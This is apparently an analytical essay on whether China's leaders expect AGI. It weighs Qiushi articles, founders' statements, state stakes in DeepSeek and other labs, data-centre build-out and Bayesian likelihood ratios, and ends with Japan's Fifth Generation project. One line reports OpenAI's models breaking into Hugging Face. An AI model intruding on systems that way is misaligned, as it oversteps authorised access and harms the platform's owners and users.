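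An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems improve themselves, or build better successors, at an accelerating rate. The journal's term, 智能爆发, is less precise, and some Chinese readers take it as "intelligence burst", which could just mean a period of fast progress. This ambiguity matters less than the one in 2023, because under either translation the warning about human survival makes sense only if the AI is very powerful.

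It is less clear whose opinion the article expresses. Some readers may see it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, according to jacquesthibs. Party outlets had published very different views over the previous five months:

- In June, Yang described AI as a tool and criticised fears that machines would replace people.
- In July, after Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should run both fast and steadily, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website listed biased algorithms, narrow information diets and misused data as risks (*让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, 2026).
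- Five days later Zhong wrote about OpenAI's models breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control of AI completely, and then a sceptic, Yann LeCun.
- In October *Qiushi* carried the article in which Liu Yunjie, the network scientist, argued for more computing power on grounds of security and "digital sovereignty" (Ginger River Review).

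In September, China dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times. With so many views in print, an analyst could support almost any account of Beijing's beliefs by choosing which article to cite.

The November text still seems to go further than the earlier ones. Zhong mostly reported what foreigners had said about human extinction, and he could easily criticize America, whose market-led approach to AI he partly blamed for the Hugging Face attack. If Sheehan is right, the printed journal has given the warning more authority than any comparable outlet had. A minor official who wanted to raise the subject could safely cite the journal.

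The timing gives another possible reason for the article. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to do "joint guardrails" for AI. An article about dangers that both countries share would have helped prepare Chinese officials for such an agreement. It may also express a sincere fear.

*Qiushi* didn't call for slower development, and neither had Zhong, who wrote that refusing to develop AI was out of the question. A government that expected extinction within a few years would presumably want to slow down, unless it thought a rival would carry on. ChinaTalk's Believer rightly points out that nobody has reason to fear extinction from AI without believing that AI could become extremely powerful. But they don't have to think it likely, and the hedger from the earlier example, who gave AGI a 10 percent chance, would worry about extinction too.

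The article is also weaker evidence about spending than about belief. In terms of the earlier model of two officials, a leader persuaded by *Qiushi* might raise his estimate of p, the chance of AGI, but lower his estimate of V, the value of extra spending if AGI came, because that spending could bring the danger closer. He might then spend less on AGI even though he thought it more likely.

### The dispute among outside analysts

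Jamestown regards AGI as an explicit state aim and treats frontier research and applications as one strategy, in which applications bring growth and public support and research brings control over the technology. On this view, quoting application targets doesn't refute the claim that the state is pursuing AGI, since applications are part of the same strategy.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion in its response to articles by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general. The articles praised China for applying AI throughout society while American companies fixated on AGI. CSET agrees that China is ahead in applying AI but says the country has not given up its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China invests in large models, embodied AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Some leading Chinese scientists,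 including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, factory robots could serve both industrial policy and AGI research.

Kyle Chan takes the other side. In the New York Times podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he said it was hard to speak of a race because the US and China have such different goals for AI. RAND and Brookings also see Beijing as mainly interested in economic uses, though Chan works at Brookings, so his view and Brookings' aren't fully independent. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that the wider Chinese AI community cares less about AGI timelines or self-improving AI than about practical applications. The programme's presenter adds that Chinese companies publish their methods and give away their models, which would make more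 sense for a company that was behind and wanted users than for one that thought it was close to a decisive lead.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by an AGI aim. Jamestown and CSET show fairly well that Chinese institutions fund research whose stated goal is AGI. Chan's evidence is about leaders' priorities for AI over the next few years. ChinaTalk applied a stricter test than either. It looked for signs that leaders think AI will surpass people in essentially all cognitive fields within years rather than decades, and found no clear sign of this in early 2025. All three findings could be true of a government that funds AGI research, wants factory software first and has no firm view about when AGI will arrive.

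Analysts disagree about how to read leaders' general language. In 2018 Xi told scientists to venture into the unexplored frontiers of AI, and Jamestown says his speech presupposed AGI ambitions even though he never used the term. By that standard, almost any speech about advanced research would count. Jamestown also cites a claim by Alibaba's chief executive to show what "the Party-state" believes, which treats a private company's opinion as the government's. Analysts who stress applications, meanwhile, can be too quick to treat a list of uses as proof that nobody expects more. CSET is right that enthusiasm for robots fits both an expectation of AGI and a focus on applications. Yang, for example, welcomes AI in robots and wants China to stop copying the West's reliance on ever more computing power, but he still thinks of AI as a tool.

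Based on the texts up to late 2026, Jamestown and CSET have the stronger case that AGI is among the state's research aims, while Chan has the stronger case about what China's leaders want most. The *Qiushi* article weakens the claim that Beijing doesn't think about AGI, but it does little to show that the Politburo expects AGI soon.

### What company heads say

Founders are much less guarded. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of the startup Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, spoke of planning for AGI based on large models and aiming to lead the world.

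In early 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu said the company's ultimate goal was AGI, which he defined as AI able to do more than 80 percent of what humans can. He reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and had made artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, the new ultimate goal.

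In 2026 Chinese developers turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI. In June *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that they were trying to close the gap with the American company Anthropic. In November jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Tse's description of a community with little interest in the subject therefore looks dated, at least for the leading companies. In jacquesthibs' impression, Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu has named superintelligence as his goal.

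These statements are weaker evidence of belief when the speaker stood to gain more from making them. Wu needs shareholders to accept years of heavy spending, so claiming that AGI will create the world's largest industry helps him whether or not he is sure of it. Zhipu took money from several state-led funds in March 2025 and had similar reasons to sound ambitious. Liang had fewer such reasons, because in early 2025 DeepSeek was funded entirely by its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, rather than by outside investors. He still had to recruit researchers, but his statements are the best evidence of belief among the three.

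Baidu's Robin Li disagreed with some other company heads, saying that the most powerful AI of the day was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Because Li sells AI, he has something to lose by saying this, which makes it more credible, unless he was also excusing his company's slower progress.

All of this can help explain how companies spend their own money. It could also affect public spending if founders persuaded leaders, and they have had the chance. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough. He reportedly discussed the government's annual work report with the premier, and the report then promised "extensive application of large AI models" and more AI-enabled phones and computers. Nothing in it indicates that he asked for a national AGI programme.

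### When a statement should change an estimate

Most official talk about AI should barely change an analyst's estimate. A statement deserves more weight if the speaker lost something by making it, if it was unprompted, or if funding followed.

A statement that could hurt the speaker is better evidence of what they believe, because people who don't mean it are less likely to make it. Praise for AGI in a plan is easy to write, so, like the large spending total in the earlier example, it would barely move an analyst who started with a 20 percent estimate that the leaders expected AGI. But suppose the leaders told provinces to accept slower growth for several years so that electricity and chips could go to one AGI project. Perhaps only 30 percent of governments that expected AGI would say this, but only 5 percent of the others would. The likelihood ratio is 6, so her estimate would rise from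 20 to 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one rare and awkward statement can be stronger evidence than many enthusiastic ones.

The April 2023 readout does poorly on the first two counts. The Politburo gave up nothing by issuing it, and ChatGPT had prompted it. The 2020 institute in Beijing does better, because nobody needed to mention AGI that year to sound up to date, and the state paid for it, though only on the scale of a research institute. The *Qiushi* article falls in between and should raise an estimate slightly. Printing such a warning was a little awkward two months after China had dismissed similar ones as fearmongering, but the coming summit gave the Party a reason to do it.

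A statement about AGI needs a rough date, even if it is sincere and the speaker risked something by making it. A leader who calls AGI inevitable may be thinking of 2028 or 2060, and only the earlier date would give them much reason to change this year's budget. Spending is the hardest of the three signs to fake, so the next step is to look for spending that makes sense only if someone in charge of it expects AGI.

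## Looking for spending that fits only AGI expectations

Five kinds of spending would be hard to explain unless someone in charge expected AGI:

- One very large training cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on one task) for the use of one or a few developers. An official who wanted growth or a promotion would rather serve many companies.
- Scarce chips moved from many users to one laboratory, which would leave paying customers and other industries short.
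- State money for training frontier models, the most capable of their day, with no promised application.
- Cuts to other priorities to pay for AI.
- Secrecy or physical security well beyond what a company or ministry normally needs.

Military planning could also produce several of these, so even a clear match would leave some doubt.

### A network for many users

The national computing network is unlikely to host a single AGI project. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes its layout as "8+10+3", meaning eight computing hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. A "cluster" here is a district with many separate data centres, which can't normally train one model together. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) points out that four of the hubs are in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia,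 where land and electricity are cheaper. The other four serve richer regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu.

The government is also building a national marketplace for renting computing power, which so far has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers. Xinhua cites a researcher at an NDRC think tank who lists film rendering, self-driving cars and finance as uses for the network, alongside training large models. Planners who wanted to reserve chips for one laboratory wouldn't need such a marketplace, although a register of available computing power would help them if they decided to requisition it.

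Regional development and cheap power explain the dispersed hubs well. In Inner Mongolia, renewable electricity costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and the air is cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months a year. A chip shortage can't explain the original choice of locations, because Beijing launched the hub programme early in 2022, before Washington's sweeping chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. A shortage may still explain why individual sites stayed small afterwards. Spreading out the hubs also doesn't prevent anyone from building a giant cluster inside one of them.

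China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. That fits the 788 EFLOPS that Tao gives for June 2025, measured in 16-bit calculations. An Nvidia H100 performs about one quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second, so the new total equals roughly 2.2 million H100s. That would be enough for about twenty clusters of 100,000 chips, but the figure covers the whole country, and many of the chips are presumably old, weak or already in use serving customers.

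The industry ministry's target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 is more useful as evidence. To reach it, capacity would have to grow by only about 40 percent a year, far below the recent pace. Planners who expected AGI around 2030 would hardly aim for slower growth just before it. However, Chinese planners often set targets they can easily beat. The official goal for AI computing in 2025 was 105 EFLOPS. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider, identified more than 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

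### The largest clusters belong to companies

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic said nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. That was out of date by late 2026, at least for the size of sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, a satellite study by a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 123,000 H100s. VNET rents data centres to other companies, so the site may hold several customers' chips.

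DeepSeek is planning something closer to an AGI cluster. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the company wants one gigawatt of computing in Ulanqab, partly in its own buildings and partly rented, and hopes to open some of it by the end of 2027 or early 2028. No Chinese company was operating a site nearly that large. Zhipu is working on a project of the same size that would use only Chinese chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) adds that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips.

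A site like this fits the first pattern well, since the developer's founder says its goal is AGI. But it is a private plan, and DeepSeek may not be able to afford all of it. 陳's *中美搶攻AI算力高地！彭博：DeepSeek計畫在內蒙古建一座1GW級AI資料中心* reports that Nvidia's chief executive has estimated the cost of a gigawatt of the best chips at about $50 billion. That is about 335 billion yuan, and DeepSeek raised about 156 billion in 2026. Huawei chips may cost less, and renting would spread the expense over several years. DeepSeek would also want a large site if it just had many customers, since running models for them takes many chips too.

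According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site that Huawei itself operates in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

There is no good evidence that Beijing has directed scarce chips to one laboratory. When officials let in a small number of H200s, several internet companies received about 10,000 each. A government with a chosen AGI project could have given one company the whole batch. DeepSeek's order will be a better test. Huawei can't meet demand, so if DeepSeek receives 160,000 chips promptly while other buyers keep waiting, someone will have given it priority. That could be Beijing, but it could also be Huawei, which would benefit from having such a well-known customer.

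### Small grants and AGI laboratories

The state's earlier AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, and ChinaTalk describes it as a way of funding dozens of small research projects. Ordinary science policy easily explains this, because spreading grants benefits many institutions and nobody has to answer for one large failure. A government exploring several routes to AGI might also fund many small projects. The megaproject predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what leaders expected in 2026.

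Some state-backed laboratories do pursue AGI by name. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is the clearest case, and researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have published a roadmap to "trustworthy AGI". CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* found from scientific papers that Chinese researchers are studying general AI, especially around Beijing. In Wuhan, Hannas and colleagues describe AGI initiatives that use the city's large computing centres and treat deployment as part of the research, exposing AI to real problems in public services and industry on the theory that it improves with use.

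Wuhan's projects come with promised applications, so they don't fit the third pattern. The city should get better services and factories from them even if AGI never arrives. Like factory robots, the projects could serve both industrial policy and AGI research, so an analyst can't use them to tell the two motives apart.

The Beijing institute fits the third pattern better, but the state could be funding it as ordinary long-range research. Giving the institute a cluster or a budget as large as DeepSeek's would be much stronger evidence that the state expects AGI soon.

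### State money in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu

In May 2026 Fortune (2026) described DeepSeek's first outside investment as a cheque from the Chinese government, with the national chip fund as lead investor. The fund was still in talks to lead the round at that point, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026). When the round closed in June, the state had supplied only about 2 percent of the 51 billion yuan. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the national AI fund about 1 billion.

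The AI fund did get better terms than the larger investors. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* reports that it alone received voting rights and was exempt from a five-year lock-up. Beijing may have wanted influence over a laboratory it considered decisive, but officials who wanted to protect public money or watch over an important company would have asked for the same rights. The fund also can't outvote Liang, because its stake was less than 0.3 percent of the company and he controlled about 84 percent.

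The state put far more money into the second round, in October. Its share rose to about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan total, or roughly 28 billion, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays The Information. The investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and two state-backed securities firms, CICC and CITIC Securities, none of which received votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.6 percent of the partnership that holds the new investors' shares. China Mobile has 7.7 percent, so it probably paid about 8 billion.

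This is the closest example in the public record of state money funding frontier training without a promised application. State companies invested billions of yuan, without getting voting rights, in a laboratory that aims for AGI. However, they could also expect to make money. DeepSeek's valuation rose by about 45 percent between the two rounds, before counting the new capital, and the company was preparing to list in Shanghai with CITIC Securities as an adviser. China Mobile has data centres in Ulanqab and could rent some of the extra capacity to DeepSeek.

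According to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, most industrial investors wanted to use DeepSeek's technology or do business with it, while financial investors cared more about returns. Many also hoped to support Chinese models. Some state funds stayed out because they wouldn't accept the investment structure. If the Politburo had ordered state investors to back an AGI project, these funds probably wouldn't have felt free to refuse for that reason.

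Moonshot also has state shareholders. In May 2026, the state newspaper China Daily reported that a Beijing AI fund, a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group and a state telecom company had invested in Moonshot (Cheng 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). It presented the investments as part of a national push for technological self-sufficiency. Zhipu had already taken money from several state-led funds in 2025.

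The state has therefore put money into at least three rival developers. This fits the official slogan that Yu quotes, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and it resembles what Beijing did with electric cars. Someone who expected AGI might also back several teams in case one failed. But if they thought the developer with the largest training run would win, dividing scarce chips and researchers among competitors would be a serious mistake.

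The available evidence shows that the state invests in these companies, but not that it tells them to pursue AGI. A small shareholding also doesn't prove that Beijing leaves DeepSeek alone, because it has other ways to direct the company, such as import permits and licences.

### What Beijing hasn't given up

Central leaders don't seem to have cut other priorities to pay for AI. The 2026 treasury bonds and the Six Networks still covered farmland and water systems, among many other things. The draft plan for state data centres could force harder choices between AI and other spending from 2027.

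The lack of sacrifice is weaker evidence about AGI expectations when the resource is electricity. Yu cites an estimate that China has twice the energy capacity of the United States. With that much power, planners can supply a large data centre without closing a steelworks, whether or not they expect AGI.

Regulators have been willing to give up speed for political control. ChinaTalk reports that Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. A government rushing to AGI might have allowed an earlier release. But licensing delays the release of a chatbot much more than the training of the next model, and the case is from 2023.

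### How well a secret cluster could hide

Beijing might have an AGI project that outsiders don't know about. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a speculative online essay, suggests that it could be at a huge military complex near the capital, where a lake could help cool the chips and hide some of their heat. The essay acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the site, and a military command centre would need secrecy anyway.

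**Power and construction.** A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that satellites can see the power lines that large sites need and the heat those sites give off. A government could hide the chips underground or in an old aluminium smelter, which already has the power supply. Small naval reactors could supply some of the electricity. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that sites equivalent to 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

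The public might still not hear about every large site. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, but only three are Chinese, as Globaia's *The Build-out* points out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so China's low count probably reflects how hard its sites are to verify. Besides satellite images, Epoch relies on permits and company statements, which a secret project wouldn't publish. Intelligence agencies can see more than Epoch can, but they may keep their findings secret.

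**Chip purchases.** The treaty proposal argues that even a classified programme would probably buy its chips through traceable channels. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, leaving 4.5 million unaccounted for. Huawei chips are harder for foreigners to trace because they needn't cross a border, but Huawei's customers would probably notice if 100,000 went missing, since waiting lists are a year long. Some hidden purchases are discovered. American officials believe that DeepSeek used banned Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026).

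Hiring and private funding both leave traces. DeepSeek advertised for data-centre managers and engineers in Ulanqab in April 2026, more than three months before Bloomberg reported the project. A secret laboratory wouldn't advertise, but colleagues would notice if dozens of leading researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that America was working on an atomic bomb partly because its physicists had stopped publishing on fission. DeepSeek never announced its first funding round, but a luggage maker that had invested through a fund revealed the price in a stock-exchange filing, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reported.

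If an analyst starts with a 10 percent estimate that China has a secret state AGI cluster, the lack of public reports of one should lower that estimate. The table shows by how much, depending on the cluster's size. The chances of public discovery are guesses.

| Size in H100s | Power needed | Chance the public would know | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 20% | 8% |
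| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 60% | 4% |
| 1 million | 1,300 megawatts | 95% | Under 1% |

A secret cluster of a million H100s would equal nearly half of China's reported AI capacity, so it can be more or less ruled out. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s remains possible, but it would be too small to compete with the leading American laboratories by training larger models.

The lack of reports about a secret cluster is even weaker evidence about whether leaders expect AGI, because most governments that expected it might not build one. Suppose 20 percent of governments that expected AGI would secretly build a cluster of 100,000 H100s, compared with 2 percent of other governments, and the public would hear about 60 percent of such clusters. The chance of hearing nothing would then be 88 percent if a government expected AGI and about 99 percent if it didn't. An analyst's initial estimate of 20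 percent that central leaders expect AGI would therefore fall only to about 18 percent.

### Private spending and the customers

Spending driven by AGI expectations is most likely in private companies, and DeepSeek is the best candidate. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang, the company's founder, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing AGI. He invested 20 billion yuan of his own money, and his terms stop private investors from demanding quick profits. Before 2026 the company had avoided outside money, a stock-market listing and commercialisation altogether. These choices suggest that he is willing to lose money for a long time to reach a goal.

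But competition explains much of it. CIW attributes the first round to the need to keep staff, after researchers left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. An official valuation let DeepSeek offer share options with a clear price. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, mentions computing capacity as well as employee benefits. DeepSeek has also been winning customers abroad with cheap models, and in September its V4.1 Flash model pushed down the share prices of two Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The shares Liang bought for 20 billion yuan soon rose in price, so his investment was less of a sacrifice than it might seem.

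The case for a commercial motive is stronger for Alibaba and Tencent, which have large cloud businesses and shareholders to satisfy. According to Brookings, Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, number of users, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. All of these can bring in revenue long before AGI. But efficiency also helps a company with few chips train better models, so competing on efficiency isn't evidence against belief in AGI.

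A consultant quoted in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round, Founder Chips In* argued that DeepSeek had no reason to match American computing budgets while it couldn't buy the best American chips. DeepSeek then raised twice as much in its second round and planned its gigawatt site. It has far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the shortage of American chips evidently hasn't removed its incentive to spend.

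The two motives would lead to different decisions when customers and researchers want the same chips. A company seeking revenue would serve paying customers first and delay the next training run. A founder who expected AGI within a few years would be more willing to turn customers away, and to keep building in Ulanqab even if a price war wiped out his profits. DeepSeek's listing should make this easier to check, because the prospectus will have to disclose its revenue and research spending.

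## Combining the evidence, and where the method fails

No single fact shows what central leaders expected when they approved the computing power network, so an analyst has to combine several weak pieces of evidence. She can multiply their likelihood ratios, as long as each piece adds new information.

The hypothesis is that the leaders who approved the network expected AGI within ten years and spent more because of it. Two analysts, A and B, both start by giving this a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). They agree on the facts but not on how well each fact fits the hypothesis. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

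| Evidence | A's ratio | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the programme | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Bundling with pipes and other public works | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Target for domestic chips | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dispersed hubs | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Official texts | 1.5 | 3 |
| All five multiplied | 0.27 | 2.92 |
| Final odds (starting odds of 0.25 × the line above) | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Final probability | About 6% | About 42% |

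The analysts turn odds into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. For B that is 0.73/1.73, or about 42 percent.

B's ratio for the dispersed hubs, for example, is closer to 1 than A's because he thinks cheap electricity would have led almost any government to put them inland. Their ratios never differ by more than a factor of two on any row. But B's is always higher, and because the ratios are multiplied together, his combined ratio is almost eleven times hers.

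A and B disagree most about the official texts. A would end at 12 percent using B's ratio of 3, and B would end at 27 percent using A's ratio of 1.5.

Each analyst uses at least one ratio that is hard to defend. A's ratio of 0.5 for domestic chips would suit a hypothesis about AGI within two years, but leaders who expected it in 2035 had good reason to want Chinese chips too. B's ratio of 3 for the texts is too high, because most of them required no sacrifice from the leaders, and the most striking one, the *Qiushi* warning, came out months after the Politburo had called for the network.

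B's ratio of 3 also doesn't account for the second half of the hypothesis, that the leaders spent more because they expected AGI. Suppose the initial 20 percent comes from a 30 percent chance that they expected AGI and a two-thirds chance that this expectation, if they had it, made them spend more. That leaves a 10 percent chance that they expected AGI but spent no more than they otherwise would have. Such leaders would be just as likely to produce the texts as leaders who did spend more, so the texts also support an alternative to the hypothesis. If expecting AGI makes the texts three times as likely, the ratio for the whole hypothesis is only 2.4, and B's final probability is 37 percent.

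### Counting one decision twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each new one is calculated given the evidence already counted. If planners decided to treat computing as a national public utility, like electricity, that one decision would both put servers in the same programme as pipes and spread the hubs across many provinces.

Suppose also that 90 percent of governments without an AGI motive would make this decision, compared with 54 percent of those with one, and that every government that made it would both bundle and disperse. The likelihood ratio for seeing the two together is then 54/90, or 0.6. But A multiplied 0.6 by 0.5 and got 0.3, as if the planners had made two separate decisions. If she drops dispersal, her combined ratio doubles to 0.54 and her estimate rises from 6 to about 12 percent.

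Beijing launched the hubs in 2022 and the Six Networks four years later, which suggests that the decisions were at least partly separate. But A's original ratio is still too strong, because the leaders of 2026 inherited the hubs and the layout is therefore poor evidence of what they believed. If A gave dispersal a ratio of 0.8 to allow for this, she would end at about 10 percent.

Double counting can also raise an estimate. Suppose the Politburo mentions AGI once and four provinces repeat the phrase in their plans. An analyst who gives each of the five texts a likelihood ratio of 1.5 gets a combined ratio of 7.6, which raises her probability from 20 to about 65 percent. Because the provinces were only copying, she should have counted just the Politburo text, which would have raised it to 27 percent.

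A more defensible calculation uses A's ratios of 1.2 for size and 1.5 for the texts, B's 0.9 for the chips, and a single 0.6 for bundling and dispersal together. The combined ratio is 0.97, which leaves the estimate at about 20 percent. On these ratios the five facts almost cancel out, so the result depends on what the analyst believed beforehand and doesn't show that the true chance is 20 percent. An analyst who started at 5 percent would stay near 5, and one who started at 50 would stay near 50.

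### When the motives won't come apart

Better arithmetic can fix double counting, but some problems would remain even if the analyst judged every ratio perfectly.

**Motives can strengthen each other.** The earlier model of the hedger and the builder added the value of AGI to the value of everything else. Suppose a leader would spend 20 billion yuan if his only motive were the expectation of AGI, 30 billion if his only motive were independence from American chips, and 100 billion if he had both. If he stopped expecting AGI, his budget would fall by 70 billion, and if he stopped wanting independence, it would fall by 80 billion. These cuts add up to 150 billion, more than he spends. AGI expectations account for 20 billion if we add them first and 70 billion if we add them last, and we can't tell from his budget which order is right.

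A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, seems to think this way. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post in which he predicted that within a year AI would probably match him at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. He also wrote that he had stayed at DeepSeek because he especially didn't want the American company Anthropic to control AGI. The more powerful he expects AI to be, the more it matters to him who controls it. Liu has no say over public budgets, but a Politburo member could reason the same way.

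**Officials and researchers relabel projects to win funds.** A city might have planned a 300 million yuan traffic-control centre as a "smart city" project in 2018 and present the same centre as an AI project in 2026. Recorded AI spending rises by 300 million yuan, although the city's plans have not changed. A laboratory that wants to build AGI can do the reverse by applying for money under "industrial software".

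American researchers faced similar incentives in the 1980s, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Strategic Computing to advance "machine intelligence". According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book about the programme, it included an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army, all intended to appeal to the military services. A Soviet analyst could have found evidence in the same plan for both ordinary weapons development and an attempt to build thinking machines. Checking what an agency bought, rather than what it called the purchase, helps with the traffic centre but not when the purchase is a computer that suits both purposes.

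**Beliefs can change after the money is committed.** A data centre that leaders approved in 2026 may not open until 2028. If they become convinced in 2027 that AGI is near, they will probably describe the data centre as preparation for AGI, and may remember approving it for that reason. Analysts can partly guard against this by using only evidence from before the approval. But they would then miss a real change of purpose if the budget stayed the same and only the users of the chips changed.

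**Officials may disagree with one another.** The hypothesis refers to "the leaders" as if they all agreed. Suppose seven people approve the network, two because they expect AGI, three because they want growth and two because they want Chinese chips. If the other five could have approved it alone, the expectation of AGI made no difference to the approval. If approval required all seven, the network depended on a belief that most of the group didn't hold. The public announcement would be the same in both cases.

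**Leaders may hide their motive.** Suppose 90 percent of governments without an AGI motive would disperse their hubs, compared with 45 percent of those that had the motive and didn't hide it. That gives A's ratio of 0.5. But governments that hid the motive would copy the ordinary layout, so 90 percent of them would disperse too. If half of the governments with an AGI motive hid it, the ratio would rise to 0.75. If all of them did, it would be 1 and the evidence would be worthless. Leaders can hide a belief by not talking about it, but a huge training cluster is hard to hide.

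Survey answers can be hard to interpret even when respondents have nothing to hide. More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents in one set of surveys saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45 percent of Americans. Zilan Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, argues that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s learned that only one response to disruption was permissible, so their optimism and fear can look the same from outside. Asking people for probabilities, as Manski proposes, would work better than asking whether they approve of AI, but it would still depend on respondents feeling free to give a pessimistic answer.

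### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

We can test this kind of analysis on a case that is long over. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), widely admired for its role in the post-war boom, began the Fifth Generation computer project. The project's technical goal was "knowledge-based information processing", according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Researchers wanted computers that could draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, using many processors at once. By the end they had built five models, one with 512 processors.

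Some of the goals sounded close to general intelligence. Charts that American officials circulated in January 1983, attached to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), describe machines that would learn, infer and handle many more general problems than existing computers. The practical targets were narrower, such as a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy, at no more than 30 percent of the cost of human translators. The charts also list what Japan hoped to gain, including higher productivity in weak sectors, energy savings, competitiveness and a way for older people to use their abilities. With hindsight, this mixture of aims looks a lot like that of the Six Networks.

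The budget was modest. The IC2 Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, puts it at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, with around 100 young engineers. That conversion uses a rate of 130 yen to the dollar, close to the rate when the project ended. The same sum would have been worth only about $220 million at the rate when it began, about 250 yen to the dollar.

American reporters gave larger figures. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) reported a government commitment of $450 million. Six years later, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) described earlier plans for a "multibillion-dollar effort" comparable to the moon landing. But MITI hadn't committed the full sum in advance. The project had three stages, and its budget was to depend on what researchers achieved along the way, according to *R&D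 History of the FGCS Project* by ICOT, the institute that ran the research.

The most influential American interpretation came from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would matter more than material resources in the new economy and that Japan, which lacked resources, had no choice but to dominate the computer industry. They therefore saw the project as an attempt to become the world's leading industrial power, and argued that America needed a large project of its own. They inferred Japan's intentions from its interests, and its likely success from those intentions, making little use of the project's budget as evidence.

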